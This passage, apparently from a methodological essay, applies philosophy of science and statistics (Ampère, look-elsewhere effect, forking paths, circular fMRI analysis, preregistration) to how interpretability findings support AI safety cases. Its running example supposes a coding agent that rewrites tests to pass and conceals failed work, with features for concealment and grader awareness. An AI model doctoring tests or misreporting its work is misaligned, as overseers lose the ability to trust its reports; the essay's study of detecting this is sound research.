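Historians disagree about how much of Ampère's work was exploratory. Assis and Chaib present him as guided by a theory. He supposed that magnets and the Earth contain electric currents, predicted from this that two wires would act on each other, and looked for the effect. Steinle, who worked from previously unknown manuscripts, finds a short exploratory phase in the first weeks, before Ampère had a definite research programme. According to Beauchemin and Staley's report of Steinle's account, the attraction experiment tested a prediction about the nature of magnetism.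 Ampère also experimented with an "astatic" needle, mounted so that the Earth's magnetism would not turn it, and there he wanted only a rule for the needle's behaviour. Hofmann (2026), in *The providential timing of scientific discovery*, credits exploration along with Ampère's metaphysical beliefs and his position as an outsider in French physics.

Published work is a poor guide to questions like this one because scientists rearrange it in light of what they eventually found. James Clerk Maxwell suspected that Ampère had done this with his final theory and had "removed all traces of the scaffolding". Readers of a safety case face the same difficulty if a developer reports a feature and a steering result without saying which came first.

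Ampère's conclusions also differed in how well they held up. His rule about the needle did. But from "the simple comparison of the facts" he also concluded that magnets are only collections of currents circling their axes, and said he could hardly see how to doubt it. Ørsted and Michael Faraday, among others, rejected this. Faraday, who began his own experiments a year later, explained the same effects with lines of force, an account incompatible with Ampère's. Steinle describes this dispute as one of the most important debates in physics in the second half of the century. Both sides accepted the regularities found by exploration, but those regularities did not settle which explanation was right.

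### How theory enters exploration

Ampère had a few needles to watch, but in 2005 Laura Franklin drew attention to "wide" instruments in genomics, which measure thousands of things at once. A DNA microarray, for instance, measures the activity of thousands of genes in one sample, so a biologist who uses one doesn't have to guess beforehand which gene matters. The method is efficient because it relies on a great deal of background theory about what genes are and what chemical traces their activity leaves.

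A sparse autoencoder is a wide instrument too. At every token it reports on every feature in its dictionary, and the investigator need not choose any of them. But each spot on a microarray carries a known DNA sequence, which the manufacturer put there, so the biologist knows what a bright spot measures before the experiment starts. An SAE's features get their labels only after training, so what a firing feature stands for is a further guess. (Both instruments also raise a statistical problem, because anyone who reads thousands of dials will find some in striking positions by chance.)

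Kenneth Waters distinguishes theory-driven experiments from theory-informed ones. In a theory-driven experiment, the experimenter checks an expectation that comes from a theory. In a theory-informed one, the experimenter uses theory to choose instruments and interpret readings, but isn't testing a particular expectation. Waters says the distinction is a matter of degree, and that a largely exploratory research programme can include theory-driven experiments. The investigator who opened the coding agent's list of active features was doing theory-informed work. The list depends on a theory of how activations break down into parts, but the investigator expected nothing in particular from this transcript.

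David Colaço argued in 2018 that an experiment can be exploratory even if the experimenter relies on assumptions about the thing under study. For example, neuroscientists stimulate areas of the brain to discover which behaviours follow. They presumably assume that these areas influence behaviour, but they leave open which behaviours each area influences. Anthropic did something similar when it steered Claude Mythos Preview with a long list of emotion directions. Peter Mättig disagrees with this broad use of "exploratory" and holds that exploration differs from theory testing because it lacks a theory of the thing under study.

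Koray Karaca's case comes from ATLAS, a detector at the Large Hadron Collider. The physicists cannot record every collision, so they need rules for choosing which to keep. Karaca calls their selection procedure exploratory because it widens the range of possible results, even though theories about new particles helped to shape it and physicists later use the data to test specific hypotheses. Beauchemin and Staley object that this criterion is too broad. Raising the beam's energy also widens the range of possible results, so it too would count as exploratory.

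Despite that objection, Karaca's example shows that data gathered without one particular question in mind can be used to test hypotheses later. A developer could record activations from a broad range of ordinary use now and state hypotheses about them later, before anyone examines the records.

### Schickore's challenge

None of this shows that exploration justifies anything. Jutta Schickore raised this objection to the whole literature in 2016. Beauchemin and Staley report her as arguing that a follower of Karl Popper, who held that scientists learn by trying to refute theories, could accept Steinle's history in full. Ampère's early experiments gave him concepts, the Popperian would say, which he used to state hypotheses that he and others could test. On this view, the early experiments help explain how the knowledge came about, but only the tests were evidence for or against it. Anyone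 who disagrees has to explain what exploration adds to the justification, and a more detailed description of what Ampère did would not explain that.

Steinle has replied that nobody can state a theory without a stable set of concepts, and that the distinction between discovery and justification is of little use for studying how such concepts form. Beauchemin and Staley agree with him about the distinction but think his reply leaves a gap. He describes concepts as forming, stabilising and settling like sediment, but these metaphors don't explain why anyone is entitled to rely on the resulting concepts.

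Their own answer starts by dividing inquiry into two modes. In the use mode, investigators use their resources (instruments, data, theories) to carry out tasks. In the critical mode, they check whether those resources were good enough for the purpose and whether the task succeeded. A claim is warranted when it results from both modes. Exploratory and theory-driven experiments can therefore use all the same procedures for different aims, and the aim determines what investigators must establish in the critical mode.

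They illustrate this with two kinds of search for new particles at the LHC. In both, physicists select collisions with a certain signature, such as an electron and two jets of particles, and compare the number they observe with the number that the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particle physics, leads them to expect. Let $N$ be the observed number, $B$ the expected number and $\sigma_B$ the uncertainty in $B$. A simple measure of the excess is

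$$Z \approx \frac{N-B}{\sqrt{B+\sigma_B^2}}.$$

With invented figures of $B=100$, $\sigma_B=5$ and $N=160$, $Z$ is about 5.4, and particle physicists usually ask for 5 before they claim a discovery.

In a targeted search, physicists choose which collisions to analyze so that the particle predicted by one theory would stand out as clearly as possible. In a "model-independent" search, they choose collisions mainly by what the detector measures well, and look for an excess of any origin. They estimate backgrounds and uncertainties the same way in both, but in a targeted search they most want to avoid announcing a particle that isn't there, while in a model-independent search they most want to avoid missing one that nobody predicted. Beauchemin and Staley conclude that critical work on a model-independent search has to support the claim that the search would have found any new signal in the collisions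 examined.

Anthropic makes a claim of the same form about its alignment assessment of Opus 4.6. On this account, a developer can use an open-ended search to support a safety claim if it has shown that the search would have found the problem. Physicists do this by simulating signals, measuring how efficiently the detector records them, and varying the conditions to see how much the result changes.

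But the LHC example doesn't quite meet Schickore's challenge. The model-independent search tests the hypothesis that the Standard Model accounts for the data. The physicists can calculate $B$ from it and decide how large an excess would count before they look at the data. They leave open only what would explain an excess. A discovery made this way therefore comes from testing the Standard Model against no particular rival, so it is not exploratory in the strict sense. Beauchemin and Staley themselves accept that investigators compare predictions with outcomes in exploratory work too.

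The example does show that investigators can decide in advance how they will recognise a result while leaving open what the result will be. Interpretability researchers can rarely do even this, because they have no equivalent of $B$. Nobody knows how many features for concealment or manipulation an honest model would show on the same transcripts. The closest equivalent so far is the control Anthropic ran on ordinary coding work when it measured evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview. Anthropic published no similar control for the open-ended search of Opus 4.6.

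Ampère's experiments suggest a better reply to Schickore. After the first deflection, he knew what a deflection looked like, and each new arrangement could have failed to produce one. For example, the needle far from the battery might have stayed still. A Popperian can say that these were small tests, and that the tests justified Ampère's conclusion. That seems right, but it concedes most of what a defender of exploration needs. Unlike a single look at a list of active features, a series of systematic variations gives a supposed regularity many chances to fail, even if nobody wrote the regularity down beforehand.

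Beauchemin and Staley admit that their account comes down to "mundane" questions of whether the means suited the ends. A reviewer who takes it seriously would ask what the investigators did that could have exposed a mistake, and would not dismiss a finding because it was exploratory or accept it because exploration is respectable science.

### What a feature dictionary assumes

Feest and Devezer worry less about whether exploration can justify claims than about what people now excuse by calling it exploration. They mainly criticize a 2012 paper on psychology's replication crisis by Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and colleagues. On their reading, Wagenmakers and colleagues count an analysis as exploratory if nobody fixed the hypothesis before seeing the data, and permit invalid statistics and selective reporting as long as the result is labeled exploratory. Feest and Devezer reply that we have no reason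 to expect misused statistics to lead reliably to discoveries. They argue that scientific exploration, like an Arctic expedition, needs a plan and proper equipment.

The strict definition of an exploratory finding faces some of the same criticism, since it is based only on something the investigator did not do. It is useful for sorting the evidence in a safety case, but it does not distinguish careful exploration from careless exploration. To judge how careful an exploration was, Feest and Devezer ask whether the investigators stated their assumptions and searched the space thoroughly.

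Using an SAE involves many assumptions before anyone looks at a transcript. Writing an activation as a sum $\sum_i z_i d_i$ assumes that the model represents things as directions that add together. Penalizing the strengths $z_i$ assumes that only a few of them matter at once. Researchers also choose the layer, the dictionary size and the text to train the SAE on. A concept may have no feature of its own if the model represents it in some other form, spreads it over several tokens, or seldom uses it in that text. Labeling a feature from the passages where it fires most strongly assumes that those passages are typical of all the places where it fires.

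These assumptions don't rule out surprises. Feest and Devezer give the example of someone exploring unknown country for food, who has to start with some idea of what food looks and smells like but may still return with a new idea of what is edible. Similarly, an SAE can turn up a concept nobody was looking for. The assumptions matter more when the search finds nothing, since an explorer who finds no food has only ruled out food they could recognise.

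The transcripts also carry assumptions. Feest and Devezer point out that designing an experiment for one hypothesis limits what anyone can later discover in its data. In the miniature safety case for the coding agent, all 500 tasks contained a test that no honest repair could pass. Investigators who read the features from those tasks can explore how the agent reports an impossible test, but not what it does when it breaks something that no test covers.

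In a thorough search, investigators would also record the uninteresting results. Feest and Devezer take this idea from the statistician John Tukey, who wanted exploratory analysts to describe the ordinary patterns in the data as well as the surprising ones. For the feature "concealing a mistake", investigators would report how often it fired across all the transcripts and where it didn't fire but should have, given its label. They would also report how many features and layers they looked at. Two striking transcripts picked as examples don't amount to a thorough search, even if the work is called exploratory.

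By this standard, Anthropic's published work is uneven. Its case studies of Opus 4.6 began with behaviour that somebody had found odd, which is a sensible way to explain that behaviour but reveals little about how much of the model the investigation covered. The steering experiments on Mythos Preview come closer to a systematic survey, because Anthropic tried many directions and, in some settings, several strengths. Moderate and strong steering sometimes had opposite effects, so an investigator who had tried only one strength would have inferred the wrong rule.

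Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook made a broader case for this kind of work in 2024. They argued that explaining an AI system piece by piece does not show how the whole system functions, and that safety requires understanding the whole. They proposed that interpretability researchers adopt the coordinated discovery strategies of the life sciences, which combine many methods to work out how a complex system is organised.

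Burian's account of Brachet suggests that this can help because several methods can expose each other's artefacts, but only if they don't all fail in the same way. An SAE and a language model that describes activations in words both use the same activations, so if those activations leave out something important, both will miss it. Agreement between an SAE and a behavioural experiment is stronger evidence. Kästner and Crook's argument is also about how to reach an understanding of a system, so a developer who follows their advice still has to say how likely that understanding is to be wrong.

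### What exploration can establish alone

Suppose the investigator of the coding agent collects two hundred more transcripts after the first, varying the programming language, the wording of the request and the number of failing tests, and reads the features at several layers. The feature "concealing a mistake" fires in nearly every report that follows doctored tests and in few of the others. Although nobody fixed a hypothesis or a threshold, the investigator has good reason to believe that the effect exists and recurs when conditions change, much as Ampère did to believe that closing the circuit turns the needle. A safety case could state that much on this evidence alone, provided the investigator reports all two hundred transcripts.

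The experiment could not show what the feature means, because a feature for concealment, for the topic of doctored tests, or for failed repairs would produce the same pattern. More varied transcripts would help only if they distinguished between these possibilities. An investigator who chooses new transcripts to do that already has a hypothesis in mind, and might as well write down the result expected under each possibility before running them.

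An investigator who only reads activations also cannot establish the cause. Ampère could open and close the circuit, so he learned that the current turns the needle, but he and Faraday still could not agree why. Steering lets an interpretability researcher intervene in a similar way, but it too can leave the explanation unsettled.

Frequency is a harder problem for interpretability than it was for Ampère, who hardly needed to ask how common his effect was because a wire acts on a needle the same way in London as in Paris. A language model can behave well on some tasks and badly on others, so how often an agent conceals failed work depends on what its users ask it to do. An investigator cannot get that rate from transcripts collected because the first one looked suspicious, however many there are. The claim in the miniature safety case, that the agent does not conceal failed work from its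 users, is about those users and their tasks.

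## Why does a claim found by searching need fresh data?

The investigator of the coding agent found the feature "concealing a mistake" by searching a long list, without having chosen it in advance, and would have recorded "hidden instructions" or "flattery" if either had fired instead. This makes the finding weaker evidence than it looks, and we can estimate how much weaker with a short calculation.

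Let $C$ be the claim that the agent conceals failed work, $\bar C$ its denial and $E$ the evidence. Bayes' theorem, written in odds, is

$$\frac{P(C\mid E)}{P(\bar C\mid E)}=\frac{P(C)}{P(\bar C)}\times\frac{P(E\mid C)}{P(E\mid \bar C)}.$$

The last factor is the likelihood ratio, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. When an investigator would have reported any striking feature, $E$ has to be "the search found something striking". The usual mistake is to take $E$ to be "this feature fired".

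Suppose the dictionary has 20,000 features, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of looking incriminating on a harmless transcript. On average, 20 of them will. The chance that none does is $0.999^{20000}$, or about two in a billion, so the search will almost certainly find a feature that looks incriminating whether or not the agent conceals anything. The likelihood ratio for such a finding is therefore about 1, and a reviewer who thought the claim 1% likely before the search should still think it 1% likely.

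Now suppose the investigator had named one feature beforehand, and that it has a 60% chance of firing if the problem is real. The ratio is $0.6/0.001=600$, which raises the probability that the problem is real from 1% to about 86%. If the investigator had named ten features, with the same 60% chance that at least one fires, at least one would fire on a harmless transcript about 1% of the time. The ratio would fall to about 60 and the probability to about 38%. With a hundred named features, the probability would be about 6%.

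One could object that the investigator knows which feature fired, and should use that knowledge. But using it gives the same answer. Suppose a real problem would show up in one feature, with the same 60% chance, and nobody knows which of the $N$ features it would be. If $m$ features look incriminating, the likelihood ratio for the whole list is

$$\frac{m}{N}\cdot\frac{0.6}{0.001}+\left(1-\frac{m}{N}\right)\cdot\frac{0.4}{0.999}.$$

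With $N=20{,}000$ and $m=20$, this is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. Each incriminating feature carries a factor of 600, but only 1/20,000 of the prior belief was assigned to it. Bayer and Seljak (2020), in *The look-elsewhere effect from a unified Bayesian and frequentist perspective*, work out this link between breadth of search and spread of prior belief for continuous searches.

Under the formula, background knowledge can also help. If the investigator had good reason to put a tenth of the prior weight on "concealing a mistake", the ratio would be about 61, much as if there had been a list of ten. This holds even if nobody wrote the weight down. But people who have just watched a feature fire are poor judges of how much weight they would have given "concealing a mistake" an hour earlier.

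### How wide was the search?

Particle physicists call this problem the look-elsewhere effect. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) distinguishes two probabilities, both calculated on the assumption that nothing new is there. The local p-value is the chance of an excess at least as large as the observed one at the place where it appeared. The global p-value is the chance of an excess that large anywhere in the range searched. *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics* (Gross and Vitells, 2010) measures the effect by a "trial factor", the global p-value divided by the local one. In the feature example, the trial factor is about 10 for the list of ten and about 1,000 for the whole dictionary.

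Physicists have no agreed definition of "elsewhere". Grosso and colleagues note that a graduate student may count only the range of one analysis, while the experiment's spokesperson could count every analysis the collaboration runs and find the student's excess unremarkable. By convention, physicists use the analyst's own range and rely on the strict five-sigma threshold to allow for the other searches. Interpretability has no comparable threshold. The investigator who reads one transcript has searched 20,000 features, but a team that spends several person-weeks on a model has also searched many transcripts, layers and tools. I would not let a safety case use the narrow count if the company chose which of the team's findings to publish.

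The example also assumes that features fire independently, which real features do not. Suppose the 20,000 features come in 200 groups of 100, and the features in a group always fire together. A harmless transcript still sets off 20 on average, but now about 18% of harmless transcripts set off a hundred or more and the rest set off none. Finding something is therefore stronger evidence than before, with a ratio of about 3.3 if the chance of finding something under a real problem is still 60%. The number of features found is much weaker evidence, because a single coincidence can set off a hundred incriminating features, which an investigator may mistake for a hundred separate pieces of evidence. *A New Step-down Procedure for Simultaneous Hypothesis Testing Under Dependence* (2015) cites a 2007 finding that strong dependence, as in microarray experiments, makes the number of false discoveries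 highly variable.

### Comparisons that nobody ran

Even a full count of features can understate the extent of the search. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) distinguishes two errors. The first is fishing, in which a researcher runs many tests and reports the best. The second involves a single test, $T(y;\phi(y))$, where $y$ is the data and $\phi$ stands for all the choices about what to include and compare. The researcher runs only this test, but would have run a different one on different data.

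Gelman and Loken's clearest example is a psychology paper which reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink. When criticised, the researchers replied that they had set out to test exactly this hypothesis, and Gelman and Loken believe them. But the researchers had combined red with pink, and a pattern in either colour alone would also have fit the theory. They counted days 6–14 of the cycle as peak fertility, whereas a similar paper from the same year compared days 7–14 with days 17–25. They also excluded 31% of the women because their answers were too imprecise or unsure. Each choice was defensible and may not have felt like one, but a p-value is valid only if the researchers would have done the same analysis whatever the data looked like.

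The investigator of the coding agent has at least as much freedom. With two versions of the prompt, three layers, three ways of choosing tokens, two thresholds for "firing" and two readings of the feature's label, there are 72 possible analyses. If each had a 5% chance of a false result and they were independent, at least one would give a false result about 97.5% of the time. The analyses overlap heavily, so the real figure is lower, but nobody can work it out from the one analysis the investigator ran.

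Gelman (2018), in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing*, adds that choices made while preparing data matter as much as the choice of test. So it matters whether the investigator had already seen the features when deciding to drop a garbled transcript or skip the system prompt's tokens. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports this problem in interpretability, where evidence about circuits does not hold up under defensible changes to the analysis.

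Searching is still useful. Gelman and Loken write that they could never have formulated their own most important hypotheses ahead of time. They have some sympathy for a researcher who answers "we found what we found", but they reply that such a researcher can no longer claim that chance alone would produce the result less than 5% of the time.

### Testing a pattern on the data that suggested it

Brain imaging has had a similar problem. An fMRI scan measures activity in around 100,000 small cubes of brain, called voxels, and researchers often pick out the interesting ones for closer study. The analysis is circular if they use the same data to choose the voxels and to test them. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) checked all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 57 papers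 and could not tell for another 20. They did not conclude that the main claims of those papers were wrong, since some claims did not depend on the circular analysis and some distortions may have been small.

The distortion can also be large. In one demonstration, researchers took brain scans of people who judged pictures of objects as either animate or inanimate, or as pleasant or unpleasant. They used all the scans to select voxels whose activity differed between any two conditions. They then split the scans, trained a classifier on one half and tested it on the other. The classifier identified both the kind of object and the judgement task with over 90% accuracy. The same procedure gave equivalent results on random numbers.

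When they selected the voxels from separate data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, but accuracy for the kind of object fell only to about 75% and remained significant. The circular analysis had made the two results from the real scans look equally impressive, and only independent data could show that the object result was partly real and the task result apparently spurious.

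An interpretability team can easily make the same mistake. It might search all its transcripts for features that separate honest reports from false ones, then split the transcripts and show that a probe built on those features works on the second half. This isn't a fair test, because the team already used the second half to choose the features. Probes also have a weakness that Kriegeskorte and colleagues describe for brain data. A flat boundary in 100 dimensions can separate 100 points perfectly even if both groups come from the same distribution. An activation usually has thousands of numbers, so a probe can fit a few hundred transcripts perfectly even if their labels are random.

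Correcting for the number of tests during the search doesn't remove the circularity. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to D. They located it with a properly corrected comparison of A with D, then used the same data to compare A with B. In 20 of 100 simulations they found a false difference between A and B, significant at the 5% level, because the search had favoured voxels in which noise raised the response to A.

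Circularity can also make a fix look effective when it isn't. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes researchers who divide neurons by their activity before a treatment, then find that the groups respond differently to it. Extreme readings tend to be less extreme the second time, with or without a treatment. Suppose a developer picks the ten transcripts on which a concealment feature fired most strongly, retrains the model and reruns those ten. The developer should expect the feature to fire less strongly even if the retraining did nothing.

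These mistakes are hard to reconstruct afterwards. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes how researchers often alternate for months between "preliminary" plots and "preliminary" tests, until they lose track of which came first. The same can easily happen over several person-weeks of open-ended work on a model's internals.

### What can make a search count

A developer can run the whole search on transcripts known to be harmless. Physicists do the equivalent in their broadest searches, one of which covered 5,036 distributions in 399 classes of collision at the Tevatron, an American particle collider. Grosso and colleagues explain that the physicists simulate data with no new particle, apply the full procedure to everything at once, and see how often chance produces an excess as striking as the one in the real data. This accounts for correlations without anyone having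 to model them.

For the coding agent, a colleague could mix the suspicious transcript with 100 harmless ones and hide which is which. The investigator would then search each one, choosing layers and reading labels as freely as before. If none of the harmless ones yields anything as striking, the false-alarm rate is probably below 3% (the 95% upper limit). If the search has a 60% chance of producing a finding when the problem is real, the likelihood ratio is at least 20, which raises a 1% prior to about 17%. But the harmless transcripts have to resemble the suspicious one. If none of them mentions doctored tests, the investigator can't tell how often the search would produce a false alarm just because a transcript mentions them.

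Statistical corrections take less work than collecting fresh data, but they protect against fewer errors. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so a 5% limit across 20,000 features becomes 0.00025% for each. A feature that looks incriminating on one in a thousand harmless transcripts has an error rate 400 times that limit. This strictness is appropriate for claiming a discovery, but a search for dangers that applies it will miss many real ones.

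Controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those reported, is a compromise. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) used this method on an SAE with 32,768 features on a small language model. He kept the 512 most active features and built a synthetic copy of each, with the same pattern of correlations but no information of its own about whether a film review was positive. A feature passed if it predicted whether the review was positive sufficiently better than its copy did. With the rate set at 10%, 129 features passed, so about 13 of them may be false. This is useful for choosing what to study next, but someone whose safety argument rests on one of the 129 still can't tell whether that feature is a false finding. Enkhbayar also concludes that the other 75% carry no relevant signal, but this goes too far because a feature with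 a weak signal can also fail such a test.

Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, warn that many interpretability findings rest on small sets of examples, and call for methods that correct for searching to be developed for circuits too. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, review methods for judging how surprising a search's winner is, given that it won. The uncertainty is close to that of an ordinary analysis if the winner was clear, but it can be so large that the data provide almost no information if the winner barely beat the runner-up. Any correction requires knowing what to correct for, and these methods need a formal description of how the search chose its winner, so they can't be used for most unrecorded exploration.

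Splitting the data avoids that requirement. The investigator explores one part freely and tests the resulting claim on the other. For instance, Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, selected features on 7,063 prompts and evaluated them on another 1,755. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) describes a smaller split, with 1,400 pairs of answers for finding features and 350 prompts held out for each model. The investigator has to split the data before anyone looks at it and keep near-copies of a prompt in the same part.

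The held-out data also stops being fresh if an investigator tests a feature on it, fails, adjusts the threshold and tries again, because the investigator is now searching that data too. *Means to valuable exploration* (Höfler, Scherbaum and colleagues, 2022) makes it a condition of confirmation that the data must not influence the threshold or how strictly the researcher applies it. Preregistration is one way to show that they didn't. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) allows some flexibility, with error bounds that stay valid if a researcher keeps checking the results and stops when they are good enough, or concentrates on suspected failures, provided the calculation accounts for this.

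A large and statistically significant effect can disappear when it is tested on fresh data. Gelman and Loken report that Nosek, Spies and Motyl found such an effect linking people's political attitudes to their performance on a perceptual task. Instead of publishing, they collected a large new sample and chose the analysis in advance. They estimated that the second study had a better than 99% chance of detecting the effect, but it found no significant link (p = 0.59).

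### When the original data are enough

A claim found by searching needs fresh data when nobody knows how often the search would find something similar by chance. If researchers have measured that rate, for example by properly running the same search on harmless transcripts, they can correct the original finding for it and still count it as evidence, even if the corrected evidence is weak.

Some effects are also too large for any plausible search to produce by accident. Suppose one feature looks incriminating on three separate transcripts. If the 0.1% rate holds independently for each, the chance that any of 20,000 features would do this on harmless transcripts is at most $20{,}000\times0.001^3$, or 1 in 50,000. It would still be unlikely even if the researcher had a few thousand ways of running the analysis. Neufeld and colleagues show the same thing in simulations where the researcher picks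 the highest-scoring candidate and calculates an ordinary 90% confidence interval for it. The interval contains the true value less than 1% of the time when there is no real effect, but 89% of the time when the effect is strong, because the search then nearly always picks the right candidate.

But this argument rules out only chance. If all three transcripts contain doctored tests and the feature responds to that topic, the 0.1% rate doesn't apply to them, and a thousand more transcripts of the same kind would make the wrong explanation look more certain.

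A claim that something happened once may need no statistics. If an investigator uses a feature to find a transcript in which the agent plainly rewrites two tests and reports success, the transcript establishes that this happened, no matter how many features the investigator checked first.

### What new prompts and new models can test

Interpretability researchers have an advantage over most of the scientists in these examples, because fresh prompts cost very little. A bound that Asiaee uses gives the number of independent prompts needed to estimate a rate to within $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$:

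$$n\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

To estimate a rate to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, 738 fresh samples are enough. A developer can run that many in an afternoon, so developers rarely have a good excuse for resting a claim about a feature on the transcript where somebody first noticed it.

The choice of new prompts determines what they can establish. More prompts of the original kind test only whether the association was a fluke. Researchers need prompts for which the two explanations predict different results to distinguish concealment from the topic alone, and a sample of users' own requests to estimate how often concealment occurs. Asiaee insists on stating the population, because an estimate holds only for the prompts and interventions it was drawn from.

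A claim about causes needs interventions on the fresh prompts. Guo and colleagues prove that, in general, you can't determine what changing features will do from evidence about when they fire, however much you have. In their example, the model Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" 35% of the time. Switching off the feature that ranked first on activation evidence hardly changed this rate, while switching off the one that ranked 23rd raised it to 40%. They chose the example after the fact, but their wider results agree. Across four model-SAE pairs, they predicted whether switching off a feature would raise or lower the score of the right answer. Predictions from the model's gradients, which measure how sensitive its output is to small changes, were right in 91–97% of cases where there was an effect. Predictions from activation patterns were right in only 17–35%,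 which is worse than chance.

New models are much harder to get than new prompts. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, criticises treating many measurements on one animal as if they came from many animals. He found this mistake in 12% of the papers in one journal issue and suspected it in another 36%. Similarly, a million prompts to one model are a million measurements on one subject. This is not a problem if the safety case is only about that model, but it is if the claim extends to other models, such as that a training method produces honest models or that a kind of search usually finds hidden goals.

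Testing such claims requires models that differ in the relevant way, but successive versions from one company share much of their data and training. Even a perfect record on a few models is weak evidence. If investigators find the planted fault in five out of five independent model organisms, their true success rate could still be as low as 55% at the usual 95% confidence level.

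## Does preregistration fix the problem?

Fresh data helps only if the investigator chose the test before looking at the data, and a reader of the final report usually can't tell whether that happened. A preregistration is a dated record of the hypotheses and analysis plan that researchers write before they see the data. They publish or seal it so that others can compare it with the final report.

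### The case for a dated plan

In *An Agenda for Purely Confirmatory Research* (2012), which Feest and Devezer criticise, Wagenmakers, Wetzels and colleagues complained that psychologists almost never commit to an analysis before they see the data. Researchers can then adjust the analysis until it gives the result they want, and reviewers have almost no way to judge how much they adjusted it. Wagenmakers and colleagues proposed that researchers register their planned analyses and call only those confirmatory. Researchers could still run other analyses but would have to label them exploratory.

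Brian Nosek and colleagues made a similar case in 2018, warning that people who confuse prediction with "postdiction", or explaining a result after seeing it, become too confident in the explanation (quoted in Choi, *Preregistration and Predictivism*). *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* defines preregistration as also requiring researchers to post the plan where others can find it and report every planned analysis.

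The psychologist Daniël Lakens has since defended preregistration with an idea from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A claim passes a *severe* test if it would probably have failed that test had it been false. A test with a 5% false-positive rate can give a claim a severity of at least 95%, provided the test's assumptions hold. *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper’s philosophy* (Rubin, 2025) is mostly critical of preregistration but explains how it can help. If researchers plan three such tests and report only the one that succeeds, the chance of at least one false success is 14%, so the guaranteed severity is only 86%, but a reader who never sees the plan would put it at 95%.

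The search of the coding agent's features is a far less severe test. At least one of the 20,000 features was almost certain to look incriminating on a harmless transcript, so the claim that the agent conceals its failures would almost certainly have passed even if it were false. The test's severity is therefore close to zero. If the investigator had named one feature in advance, with a 0.1% false-alarm rate, the severity would have been 99.9%.

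Höfler and colleagues propose separating confirmation from exploration by severity. An analysis is confirmatory if the claim had a high risk of failing and nobody lowered that risk by making choices in response to the data. They admit that a careful researcher could meet this condition without preregistering. But because outsiders can't check, Höfler and colleagues would accept only preregistered analyses as confirmatory until someone finds a better form of control. Readers will then sometimes treat sound confirmatory work as exploratory, which Höfler and colleagues think psychology has to accept after so many exaggerated results. A safety reviewer has a similar reason for strictness when the company making the argument also wants to release the model.

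### Why a prediction might count for more

*Predictivism* is the view that a successful prediction supports a theory more than fitting known facts does. Astronomers knew about an irregularity in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it with general relativity, yet physicists still counted it as strong support for the theory, so the reason can't be timing alone. Many predictivists therefore ask whether the theorist used the fact to build the theory, and Einstein did not use Mercury's orbit to build his.

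On the strong version of predictivism, which Choi attributes to Ronald Giere, facts used to construct a hypothesis are no evidence for it, because they had no chance of refuting it. Choi suspects that Nosek and colleagues implicitly hold something similar, and notes that few philosophers do. But the case for preregistration doesn't depend on the strong version. Weak predictivists think a successful prediction is only a sign of some other virtue, such as severity in Mayo's account, and Choi finds a reason to preregister in each of their accounts.

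In Patrick Maher's example, someone tosses a coin 99 times. Peter correctly writes down all 99 results beforehand, while Adel writes them down afterwards. Both then predict that the next toss will land heads. Peter is more believable because he presumably has a method that works. A guesser would match his record about once in 6 × 10²⁹ attempts. On this account, readers need a researcher's whole record of predictions, including the failures. A registry can give them a more complete record than journals can, because journals are more likely to publish positive results.

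Marc Lange replied that Adel would be just as believable if the tosses had alternated between heads and tails. Lange cares about whether the results fit a pattern or form an arbitrary list. Choi points out that researchers can manufacture a pattern by leaving results out, and gives an irregular sequence of 35 tosses that alternates perfectly once 15 are removed. Someone who had seen a plan for 35 tosses would notice that 15 were missing and ask about them.

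John Worrall's version applies most directly to interpretability. He argues that when scientists adjust a theory to fit an awkward fact, the fact supports the adjusted theory only for people who already accept the general theory. Philip Gosse reconciled fossils with a young Earth by supposing that God had created them looking old, which could persuade only creationists. The general theory gains support when the adjusted theory makes a further prediction that succeeds. For example, astronomers explained the odd motion of Uranus by supposing another planet existed, and then found Neptune.

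Anthropic suggests that its SAE for Mythos Preview was too small to have learned a feature for awareness of a grader. This is a reasonable adjustment, but so far it gives no support to the general idea that features reveal what a model is aware of. Anthropic could go further by registering two predictions before it trains a larger SAE, namely that the SAE will contain such a feature and that the feature will fire on the same tokens.

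### Does the date matter to the evidence?

*Preregistration of exploratory research* calls it a logical fallacy to generate and test a hypothesis with the same data. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* (Devezer et al., 2021) disputes such rules and argues that preregistration neither ensures statistical rigour nor is necessary for it. An analysis is valid if the calculation accounts for the choices that led to it, regardless of when researchers made those choices. A researcher who sticks to a faulty plan can also do worse than one who abandons it.

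For example, the investigator might register Student's t-test, which assumes that two groups vary equally, to compare a feature's average strength in 20 false reports with its average strength in 80 honest ones. If the true averages are equal but the strengths vary twice as much among the false reports, the test will wrongly find a difference about 18% of the time instead of 5%. Welch's t-test, which doesn't assume equal variation, would keep the rate at about 5%.

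According to Höfler and colleagues, Szollosi and Donkin argue similarly that whether a study was preregistered has no logical connection with its quality, and that researchers can change an analysis after seeing the data without making the test less rigorous. On this view, preregistration can also distract from the bigger problem of underdeveloped theories. This criticism fits interpretability well, because investigators have no theory for deciding which layer to read or how strongly a feature must fire, and preregistering layer 20 doesn't give them one.

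Höfler and colleagues accept the logical point but reply that readers can't tell a harmless change from a self-serving one. They add that researchers can often plan for the change by registering one analysis to use if an assumption holds and another if it fails.

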